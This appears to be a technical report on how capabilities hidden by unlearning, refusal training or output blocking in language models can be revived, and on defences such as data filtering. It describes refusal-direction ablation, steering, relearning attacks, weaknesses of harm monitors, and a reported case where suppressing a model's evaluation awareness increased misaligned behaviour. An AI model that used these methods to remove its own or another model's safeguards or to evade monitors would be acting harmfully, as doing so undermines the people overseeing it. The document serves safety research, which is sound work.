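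If a user asks the trained model about a dangerous virus, the later layers receive something close to noise and the answer is a guess. But the loss applies only to activations at one layer, so a model could satisfy it by detecting the topic and scrambling those activations, without changing the weights that hold the facts. The topic is also hard to separate from related material. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports a single-word overlap of 27.5% between the cybersecurity texts to forget and those to retain, and 20.8% for biology.

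*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) tested two unlearning methods, RMU and LLMU. Rewording a question or putting five solved examples before it could raise accuracy on the supposedly forgotten material more than tenfold. Further training on unrelated data restored almost all of the original performance. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), RMU lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions to 28.7%, where guessing would score 25%. After retraining, the model scored 54.6%.

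Some unlearning methods train the model to give low probability to particular sentences. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) finds that these methods mostly suppress the wording used in training. When tested with new wording, 77–87% of the models they produced still held the knowledge that was meant to be removed. Methods that edit the weights directly did better on new wording but damaged knowledge that the model was meant to keep.

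Further training could partly undo the supplier's unlearning by accident, for example if the bank's contractor fine-tunes the assistant on the bank's product leaflets. Researchers disagree about which texts are most likely to have this effect. *BLUR* (2025) found that models recovered more of what they had unlearned when the new material overlapped more with it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) treats sentence structure as more important, and reports that a model can recover a fact about one person after training on similarly structured sentences about other people.

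### How little it takes to bring a skill back

In most of these experiments, nobody can be certain that the skill was still in the model before retraining began. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding skills they knew the models had. They trained models to perform well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. One locked model with seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) wrote good programs with the password and imitated the poor programs of a one-billion-parameter model without it. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models without the password and measured how much of the hidden performance came back.

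For programming and mathematics, training on a single good worked solution was often enough to recover most of the suppressed capability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a full solution. Training on one subject also unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password.

An attacker without good solutions to train on could let the model attempt problems and reward it for correct answers. This recovered most of the programming ability but worked much less well for mathematics, because the lock made the model's answers so weak that few were correct and there was little to reward. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that their lock is a simple conditional rule, and that a skill hidden for other reasons might be less prominent in the model and harder to bring out.

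Donoway and colleagues' *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measures how few parameters need training to elicit a capability from a pretrained model. The researchers trained small, randomly chosen sets of parameters and measured how much of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one each set closed. Training 10 to 100 parameters could close up to half of the gap, and training a few thousand to a few tens of thousands closed 95% of it. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about as much as two lines of text. A change that small cannot contain a new body of knowledge, but it might direct a model towards something it can already do.

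The method has limits. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) describes updates of less than a kilobyte that often perform nearly as well as full fine-tuning, but only in large models and only when the training rewards correct answers. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, training on just 29 examples of worked reasoning substantially improved a model with 32 billion parameters, while versions with 7 billion and 1.5 billion gained little or got worse. The most likely explanation is that the larger model already had most of the skill and the smaller ones did not. In all three studies, however, nobody had tried to suppress the skill.

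### Chameleon's missing pictures

A developer can also leave a skill intact and block its output. Meta's Chameleon handles text and images as a single stream of tokens, and could originally produce both. When Meta released the weights in June 2024, it disabled image generation, so the public version accepted images but replied only in text.

Within weeks, a project called Anole restored Chameleon's ability to generate images. Anole froze nearly all of the seven-billion-parameter version and trained only the part of the final layer that scores image tokens, which has fewer than 40 million parameters. Training used 5,859 images and took about half an hour on eight graphics processors. Chameleon represents an image with 1,024 tokens, so the training images came to about six million tokens, compared with trillions in pretraining.

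Anole did not change the earlier layers, so they must still have been able to work out what a picture should contain. Meta had also given the public version some safety training, so image generation was not blocked purely at the interface, but that training had not removed the model's ability to generate images.

### Stored skill or fast relearning

Quick recovery does not prove that a model retained a skill. A Spanish speaker who has never known Portuguese can learn it in months. Similarly, a model that has truly lost its knowledge of virology but kept the rest of its biology might relearn virology quickly.

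The usual way to separate the two is to train a control, a model that never had the skill but is otherwise as similar as possible. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) uses the ideal version, a model trained from scratch on everything except the material to forget. Both models then get the same retraining, and the figure of interest is

$$\text{excess recovery} = R_{\text{suppressed}} - R_{\text{control}}$$

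where $R$ is how much of the skill each model shows afterwards. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) applies a measure of this kind to image classifiers, and in many cases finds that the model that once knew a category recovers more than the control.

Jain and colleagues ran such a comparison on models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned several models to stop writing stories with a twist and then trained them to write twists again. The control had never seen a twist in pretraining. Some of the fine-tuned models were still producing plenty of twists when the retraining began, which gave them a head start, so the fairest comparison is with the two that started level with the control:

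| Share of stories with a twist | Start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed model, first version | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Suppressed model, second version | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Control | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The suppressed models recovered faster than the control, so something had survived in their weights. But the control more than doubled its share within 30 steps and caught up by 3,000. Without it, all of the suppressed models' recovery would have looked like stored skill. Nearly all the percentages in the original results are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from a small number of stories. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) cites a stricter experiment, in which a once-capable model still recovered faster after researchers had made it behave like a control that had never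 had the capability.

A control may require pretraining a large model a second time, but factual knowledge can be tested with less compute. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts, then tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first set. For example, a model cannot work out the date of an election from the date of an unrelated battle, so if it gives the right election date after relearning only the battle's, the election date must have been in the weights. The retrained models regained 88% of their original accuracy on the facts they had not been shown again.

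This is the strongest evidence that unlearning left knowledge in place, because fast relearning cannot explain it. The test is hard to apply to skills, because practice on one problem is expected to help with the next.

For skills, one can instead measure how much information the model takes from its retraining. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a quantity for this, the excess description length (EDL):

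$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

The model predicts each of the $n$ training answers before training on it, and $\ell$ is its loss on that answer in bits, which is higher when the model gave the answer a lower probability. $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the average loss on new questions after training. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no and the model starts at chance, where the loss is one bit per answer. If it answers everything correctly after three examples, the EDL is about three bits. If it stays at chance for 500 examples before it learns the task, the EDL is about 500 bits.

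A low total EDL suggests that training elicited a skill the model already had, while a high total suggests that training taught a new one. A rise in EDL per example during training is also a sign of teaching, because a model that must learn many separate pieces before it can do a task gains more from each example as the pieces come together. *Bits That Count* reports that eliciting a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a comparable level and, based on controlled experiments, attributes the difference to what the model knew beforehand. However, EDL varies with the training method, and it can spike misleadingly at the start when a model is only learning the required answer format.

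EDL still cannot fully distinguish a stored skill from one the model can quickly assemble from related skills. The distinction matters to defenders, though not to attackers, who need the same effort either way. Removing all of a model's knowledge of virology will not help much if the model can rebuild it from the rest of biology.

### Where suppression went deeper

Some suppressed skills have been harder to recover. In a small test with 18-million-parameter models, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models that had learned a skill under the lock from the beginning needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that had been locked after learning it, although the amounts were still small. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) locked models by a different method and found that, on a programming task, none of the prompting techniques they tried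 restored the skill and only fine-tuning did.

Unlearning methods have also improved, though not always by much. In the cybersecurity test on Llama-3.1-8B, adding a technique that steers training away from the most general features of the text narrowed the rebound from 26.0 to 22.5 percentage points and preserved much more of the model's general knowledge. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports a better result for JensUn++: forgotten knowledge did not resurface after further training on the material the model was supposed to keep. That is a realistic test of the accidental recovery the bank's contractor might cause, but it is much gentler than retraining on some of the forgotten facts, as Deeb and Roger did. Deeb and Roger also caution that facts researchers add by fine-tuning just before unlearning may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining, so tests that use added facts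 can make a method look stronger than it is.

*UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with controls retrained without the forgotten images. For faces, every unlearned model recovered more than the control, which suggests that the information was still stored. For handwritten digits, they all recovered less, although these results come from a single run. A model that had lost its knowledge of a digit should relearn it about as fast as one that had never seen it. Slower relearning suggests that unlearning added something to the weights that hinders recovery, and an attacker who gets past it may still recover the knowledge.

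## How changing activations revives a suppressed capability, and who can do it

Retraining can revive a suppressed capability, but someone who can change the model's activations may not need it. Steering can revive the capability without changing any weights, and the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand.

### Adding and removing a direction

To make a steering vector, a researcher runs the model on two sets of inputs that differ mainly in one respect, then subtracts one set's average activations from the other's:

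$$v = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the residual stream at a chosen layer for input $x$, the inputs in $A$ have the property of interest, and those in $B$ lack it. While the model handles a new request, the researcher adds a multiple of the vector:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from the property.

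Suppose a model's residual stream held three numbers instead of thousands. The average is $(5, 1, 2)$ when the model answers in German and $(1, 1, -1)$ when it answers in English, so the difference is $v = (4, 0, 3)$. A customer then asks the bank's assistant in English about overdraft fees, and the stream is $(1, 6, -2)$, where the 6 stands for the topic. Adding $v$ once gives $(5, 6, 1)$. The first and third numbers are now close to the German averages and the topic is unchanged, so the assistant explains overdraft fees in German.

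The dot product $\hat v \cdot h$ measures how much German there is in the activations $h$, where $\hat v = (0.8, 0, 0.6)$ is $v$ divided by its length, 5. It is $-0.4$ for the original English question and $4.6$ after steering. If a later layer switches the answer to German when the dot product reaches 2.5, then steering with $\alpha = 0.5$ gives 2.1 and doesn't change the language, while $\alpha = 0.6$ gives 2.6 and the whole answer comes out in German.

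Real models can change behaviour almost as abruptly. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B towards various personalities while also putting examples of each personality in the prompt. The effects of steering and examples on the log-odds of the behaviour added together, so its probability barely moved at first, then rose steeply, then levelled off. An attacker who can steer only weakly might therefore compensate by adding examples to the prompt.

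A researcher can also remove a direction:

$$h' = h - (\hat v \cdot h)\,\hat v$$

If a customer writes in German and the stream is $(5, 6, 2.5)$, its dot product with $\hat v$ is 5.5. Subtracting $5.5\,\hat v$ leaves $(0.6, 6, -0.8)$, which has no German component. The topic is still there, and the model answers in English.

Geometrically, the activations are a point in space and $\hat v$ is an axis. Removal flattens the space along that axis, so two points that differed only in their position along it become the same point. A neuron whose key lies along the axis now always receives zero, while a neuron whose key is at right angles to it receives the same value as before. If training has taught a model to withhold a skill by moving its activations along one axis, and the skill itself depends on the other few thousand, flattening that one axis stops the withholding and leaves the skill almost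 intact.

### The refusal direction

Refusal is close to this ideal case. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared activations on harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction that largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests when removed, and made it refuse harmless ones when added. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

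An attacker can make the removal permanent by editing the weights so that no layer writes along the direction. This edit is mathematically equivalent to removing the direction during each run, and it produces a modified model that other people can download. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at less than $5. Unlike fine-tuning, the method needs no examples of harmful answers.

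The edit's success varied with the model and the system prompt. On a broader set of harmful requests, the edited Qwen 7B complied 79% of the time. The edited Llama-2 7B complied 23% of the time with its standard system prompt and 80% without it, and anyone who has the weights can leave the prompt out.

The models lost little besides refusal. In the largest model from each of the five families, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic rose or fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, where scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Many of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, so a change to refusal could plausibly affect the answers.

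### More than one direction

Arditi and colleagues said that they did not know what their direction meant, and that it might represent harm or danger instead of refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence for separate harmfulness and refusal directions. A chat model reads the user's instruction and then formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. At the last token of the instruction, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, and after the formatting tokens they clustered by whether the model would refuse.

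The researchers then appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm. Steering a harmless request along the harm direction changed the model's answer from no to yes, but steering it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at no. Removing the refusal direction may therefore leave the model's assessment of the request in place. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) cites later work that found a harm direction after researchers had removed refusal.

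A defender could try to use that assessment to detect jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its training or instructions forbid. According to the 2025 work's own summary, a detector built on the assessment caught 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks in one model, while a separate safety model caught 17.8%. More recent tests are discouraging. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors* tested such detectors on 15 models and found them no better than the models' own refusals at the same number of false alarms. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that the harm and refusal readings rose and fell together, which limits how much the harm reading can add. In any case, an attacker who controls the activations can change the reading or switch the detector off.

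Refusal has more structure than one direction can describe. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found several independent directions that affect refusal, as well as cones in which every direction does. They report on their project page that larger models appear to have cones with more dimensions. They also warn that two directions at right angles may still interact, because later layers combine them in ways that simple geometry doesn't capture.

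In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including replies to incomplete questions and to requests beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of the 11 had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for example whether it cited a policy or asked for more information.

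Removing the safety direction had a more selective effect. It almost eliminated refusals of harmful requests, but the models still declined about 30–50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or otherwise unsuitable. A bank's assistant altered this way might write the fake fraud alert and still ask a customer which account they meant.

*SOM Directions Are Better than One* (Piras, Mura and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing several directions suppresses refusal more effectively than removing one. A forum post, *Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models*, likewise reports that removing a single direction fails on some recent models and removing several succeeds.

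An attacker may not need to target the refusal direction to suppress refusal. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) describes a direction for a compliant persona that suppresses refusal when added. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model. Exact opposites would have a cosine of −1, so adding the persona direction was not simply subtracting the refusal direction. A defender who monitored only the refusal direction might miss the cause.

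In models that write out their reasoning before they answer, the written reasoning also influences refusal. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered one such model, with eight billion parameters, on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. The steered model complied with 39% when it kept its original reasoning and rewrote only the answer, 70% with no reasoning, and 94% when it wrote new reasoning under steering. Without steering, it still complied with 48% when given the reasoning it had written while steered.

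The original reasoning evidently made the model more likely to refuse. An attacker with full access can remove that protection by steering from the start. The 48% figure may matter more, because it shows that text alone can produce about half of the effect.

### What came back in unlearned models

Unlearning ought to be harder to reverse than refusal training. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, after three kinds of training to suppress hazardous biology knowledge. The two unlearning methods were RMU, which scrambles activations on the forbidden topic, and negative preference optimization (NPO), which makes the unwanted answers less probable. For comparison, they also used DPO to teach the model to refuse the topic.

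For each layer, they then found the direction in which the trained model's activations differed from the original's and removed it as the model ran. The scores are for four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing would get 25%.

| Training | Hazardous biology | After removal | General knowledge | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | – | 58.1% | – |
| RMU | 29.9% | 64.7% | 57.1% | 57.3% |
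| NPO | 29.5% | 45.1% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 50.7% | 49.7% | 46.7% |

Removing the directions completely eliminated RMU's effect. The researchers removed the same directions for all 1,273 questions, so the directions are very unlikely to have supplied the answers. Since the weights also did not change, the knowledge must have been in them throughout.

NPO held up better. Removal recovered a bit less than half of the lost accuracy and lowered the model's general knowledge score by 6.5 points, which suggests that the suppression was mixed up with things the model needed. NPO might also have deleted some of the biology knowledge. But a failed recovery can equally mean that the attack was weak, and here it partly was, since fine-tuning on ten examples of permitted material that did not overlap with the hazardous topics brought accuracy to 52.7%.

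The main version of the attack requires a copy of the original model, which an attacker could simply use instead, so it is better understood as a test of what the weights contain than as a method a thief would use. Łucki and colleagues also developed a version that does not need the original. They cite earlier work in which removing a single direction across all layers raised an RMU model's score to 54.2%.

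The scores are also weak evidence of whether the revived model would be useful. The researchers took whichever of the four letters the model gave the highest probability, so a model that would have refused or produced gibberish could still score well. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that requiring a one-letter answer itself weakens refusal. When Łucki and colleagues revived the RMU model with specially optimised text instead of steering, it could hold a conversation again, but its answers to the biology questions were often wrong and overconfident.

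### Willingness and competence

Removing a refusal can get a model to answer, but it doesn't add knowledge the model lacks. If a model was never trained on Icelandic, no "answer in Icelandic" vector will make it fluent, because a few thousand numbers cannot hold a vocabulary and a grammar. Even when the model has the knowledge, the method used to remove the refusal may make the answer worse.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this damage. It is hard to check whether a model's instructions for a weapon would work, and dangerous to try. The researchers therefore made models refuse ordinary mathematics and biology questions, by instruction or by training, and then jailbroke them. The tax is the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

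$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{jailbroken accuracy}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

The tax covers only questions that the jailbroken model answers, so a failed attack doesn't inflate it. The highest tax was 92%, which would take a model that normally got 94% of its sums right to below 8%. The researchers also reworded sums to involve bombs and other sinister objects, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training made it refuse most of them. When jailbreaks succeeded, that model lost up to 26% of its accuracy.

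Performance fell most under attacks that had a second model rewrite the request until the first one accepted it. It fell little when the refusal was fine-tuned away or the prompt was filled with examples of compliance. The loss therefore seems to come mostly from how an attack changes the question, not from removing the refusal.

More capable models may lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 prompt-based jailbreaks on five Claude models. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to maximum effort, lost 7.7%. The strongest attack reduced Opus's accuracy by about 2%. Nikolić and colleagues had seen no such improvement in Llama models with between 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, but they used different attacks. Nineteen of the 28 attacks on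 Claude hid the request in a cipher, which the weaker models often could not decode. Accuracy also fell more on tasks that required more reasoning than on those that mainly required recall.

Neither study tested steering. Steering doesn't change the user's question, so one would expect it to reduce capability only slightly, and the small changes that Arditi and colleagues measured are consistent with this. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), scores on two general tests typically changed by less than 5% under a range of vectors. But in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), a method for making Llama-3.3-70B more honest lowered its score on a test of general knowledge by 16 points. The method steered only text that fell on the wrong side of a threshold, but this included ordinary text.

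### Models that recover, and training them to resist

Steering sometimes fails because the model returns to its task partway through an answer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards irrelevant ones. For example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible account of probability.

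With steering, Llama-3.3-70B explicitly started over and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 trials. The four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Without steering, no model started over in 7,892 trials. Adding an instruction to stop and get back on track when going off-topic raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate to 14.8%.

The model corrects itself partly because it reads its own output. When the researchers gave an unsteered copy the beginning of an off-topic answer, it also corrected itself, and more successfully. But the preceding text doesn't fully explain how well the steered model stayed on topic after a correction. The researchers found 26 internal features associated with self-correction, and switching them off reduced the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%.

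This is a weak defence. Recovery was rare and occurred only within a narrow range of steering strengths, and an attacker with full access could switch off the same features. The experiment also tested steering that distracts a model, not steering that removes its refusals. An answer about body positions is plainly wrong for a question about probability, but a model steered into writing a fake fraud alert is producing what the user asked for, so its own text is less likely to make it stop. McKenzie and colleagues also point out that the same resistance could interfere with steering that a developer uses for safety.

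Latent adversarial training tries to build in resistance deliberately. During training, the developer repeatedly searches for the change to the activations that does most to bring out the unwanted behaviour, and then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite it. In symbols, the developer seeks

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x \left[\, \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L\big(h_\theta(x) + \delta\big) \right]$$

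where $\delta$ is the change, $\varepsilon$ is the largest size allowed and $L$ is a loss that is high when the model misbehaves. The attraction is that the developer need not guess which prompts an attacker will try, because many different prompts may work through similar changes in the activations.

The limit $\varepsilon$ is also the method's main weakness. If it is small, an attacker can make larger changes than any used in training, and if it is large, the model may learn to refuse harmless requests as well. Very strong steering tends to turn the output into repetition or nonsense, which gives the defender some margin. But the search for the worst change is only approximate, and it covers only the behaviours the developer thought to include. Most importantly, the resistance is stored in the weights, and anyone who can steer a downloaded model can also change its weights by retraining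 it. Training against changed activations does not prepare a model for this.

Two related defences also act on internal directions. *HARC* (2026) ties the harm and refusal directions together, because jailbreaks exploit the separation between them. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains models to keep their activations consistent under attack and then tests whether subtracting a single direction undoes the defence. The results were mixed. In three of the four models used to check an earlier result, none of the steering strengths tried cleanly reversed the model's behaviour. This is mildly encouraging, but untested strengths might still do so.

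### Who can reach the activations

The threat of steering comes from people who can access the model's internals, which the bank's customers cannot do through a chat window. A successful steering attack does not show that customers could get the same result by typing, because Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost surely no prompt can exactly reproduce a steered state.

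By far the largest group of people who can change a model's activations is those who run open-weight models on their own or rented hardware. They need nobody's permission, and the developer cannot see what they do. Arditi, Łucki and their colleagues have fully demonstrated the attack in this setting.

What they gain depends on how good open-weight models are. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The gap for a particular dangerous skill could be wider or narrower, especially if developers removed relevant material before training. Still, if a closed model is the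 first to acquire a capability, its developer should probably expect an open-weight model to have something similar within a year.

Developers can steer their own closed models, including leading ones. Mishra and colleagues cite a test in which Anthropic used steering to suppress Claude 4.5's awareness that it was being evaluated. The model had given almost no unsafe responses in standard tests, but steering made them more common, and in one trial 8% of its behaviour was misaligned. A rogue employee with the same tools could misuse steering, though the test shows only that the tools exist.

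Some companies have sold limited access to model internals as a service. Goodfire's Ember let customers search for and adjust features inside open models over the internet, and McKenzie and colleagues used it to find their 26 features. The operator of such a service can restrict which vectors customers apply and how strongly, but doing this effectively takes more than blocking the refusal direction. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* found that steering for other purposes could also make jailbreaks more successful. A customer could also combine a weak, permitted vector with a persuasive prompt, as Bigelow and colleagues' results suggest. Both effects have been measured in the laboratory, but their use against a commercial steering service is hypothetical.

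Someone who stole a closed model's weights could steer it too, and weights have leaked before. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. That leak required no break-in, and the weights of a leading commercial model are presumably much better guarded, but a restricted release offers little protection once a single recipient shares the files.

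An intruder who controls the software that runs a model could add a vector to its activations during every customer's requests, or only during their own, without stealing the weights. It is well established that attackers can gain this kind of access. In 2024 the security firm Oligo described a campaign against servers running Ray, a program for distributing AI workloads across many machines, in which attackers mined cryptocurrency and stole credentials. Steering a model with the same access is technically straightforward, but the Ray campaign did not demonstrate it.

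Memory faults are the most unusual route. Repeatedly reading certain locations in a memory chip can disturb neighbouring cells and change a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse. In 2025, University of Toronto researchers used this method on a graphics processor, in an attack called GPUHammer, and ruined the accuracy of image classifiers by changing bits in their weights. *PrisonBreak* (2024) had reported that changing fewer than 25 well-chosen bits could stop a language model refusing. Neither attack targeted a model in commercial service. That would generally require an attacker to share a physical processor with the victim, know where the important weights sit in memory, and get past error-correcting memory, which repairs most single-bit faults. Faults in weights are also more useful to an attacker than faults in activations, because the model constantly overwrites its activations, while a changed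 weight affects every request until the operator reloads the model.

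## Removing a capability from a model

Steering and retraining can revive a capability only if some of it remains in the weights, so the most direct defence is to remove it completely. Debloating tools do this for software by identifying what a deployment needs and removing the rest. Most unlearning methods instead target specific material for removal, such as hazardous virology, and keep everything else.

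Mistakes in debloating are therefore easier to notice than mistakes in unlearning. If a tool removes something that users need, as with the image uploads in WordPress, someone will soon complain. But if a developer forgets to list a dangerous skill for unlearning, the model keeps it, and it may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

### Models that know only what they need

Some researchers want to remove unneeded capabilities from models, much as debloating tools remove unneeded code from programs. In *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (2023), Stephen Casper argued that language models should know only what they need to. Casper cited experiments in which as few as ten fine-tuning examples undid a model's safety training, which suggests that the training had not removed the harmful capabilities.

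*On Passive-Scoping as a method for Large Language Model Robustness to Jailbreaks* (Hernandez, 2025) develops passive scoping, in which the developer specifies what a system should retain and restricts everything else by default. This applies least privilege, the rule that each user or request gets only the access its task requires. The argument for passive scoping is that developers cannot foresee every attack or unwanted skill, so a list of forbidden ones will always have gaps.

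Hernandez tested the idea with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. In principle, a filter built on a sparse autoencoder can pass along only the features that a permitted task uses. The filters improved safety more than prompting or LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights frozen. Hernandez concludes that the filters still need improvement. An attacker with full access to the model could also remove a filter placed between its layers.

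The capabilities a model needs are hard to specify, even for a narrow task. A customer might tell a bank's assistant that she missed a payment because her basement flooded while she was in hospital. The assistant has to understand this, but it doesn't need expertise in plumbing or medicine. *On the Creation of Narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) found in experiments on an artificial task that a network sometimes had to train on a wide range of skills to learn a narrow one that built on them. Perhaps because it is hard to specify what a model needs, most of the evidence on deletion comes from methods where developers specify what to remove rather than what to keep.

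### Leaving documents out of training

A developer can avoid the need to delete knowledge from a model by never training the model on it. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, leaving out biology documents that might help someone make weapons. A keyword search flagged every document that contained at least two suspicious terms, about 8% of the collection. For most of the training, the researchers dropped all the flagged documents. For a final stage with more specialised text, they also tried using a small classifier to pick out the harmless ones and put them back. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

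Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the usual multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version of the test that scored each possible answer separately, so that the model could not compare them. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

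Fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles, harmless retraining of the kind the bank's contractor might do, did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models. But it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that, like RMU, scrambles a model's activations on the forbidden topic. The researchers also tried adding documents full of false biology, hoping to make the real knowledge harder to restore than filtering alone did. This gave no clear benefit over filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores.

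Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's margin over chance, but that margin was only 8.7 percentage points to begin with. Performance on general knowledge, prose and code did not fall significantly.

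The classifier that did best on artificial test documents took too much compute to run on all the training data, so Chen and colleagues tried it as a second check on documents that a less compute-intensive classifier had flagged. Models trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

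Siddiqui and colleagues note that removing a capability by filtering training data depends on finding almost all the data that gives rise to it, and that tracing a capability to particular data is an unsolved problem. If the filter misses too much, the developer has to pay for another training run.

### Filtering single words

Filtering training data by whole documents is a crude way to remove a capability. GPT-2 picked up some basic French from training on English web pages, a few of which quoted a little French. A document filter would have to discard every page that quoted French or leave the French in.

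Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, the subject closest to it. Their classifier used the text on both sides of each token, since a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. The other version also replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

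The researchers measured the effect by estimating how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, it would need about a thirtieth of what the filtered model had used when documents were filtered, and less than a seven-thousandth when tokens were replaced. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on medical exam questions, and one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". They did slightly worse than normal on biology and no worse in other subjects.

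Removing medical knowledge might have made the models harder to control, because a model that cannot recognise a dangerous question may not refuse it. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The token-filtered model trained with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered the others. The document-filtered model refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model only had to distinguish words it had learned from words it had not. That would be enough for a blanket refusal but would not help a model treat two forbidden subjects differently.

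When the researchers deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by filtering more aggressively, but this makes the model worse at everything else.

### Confining knowledge to parts that can be deleted

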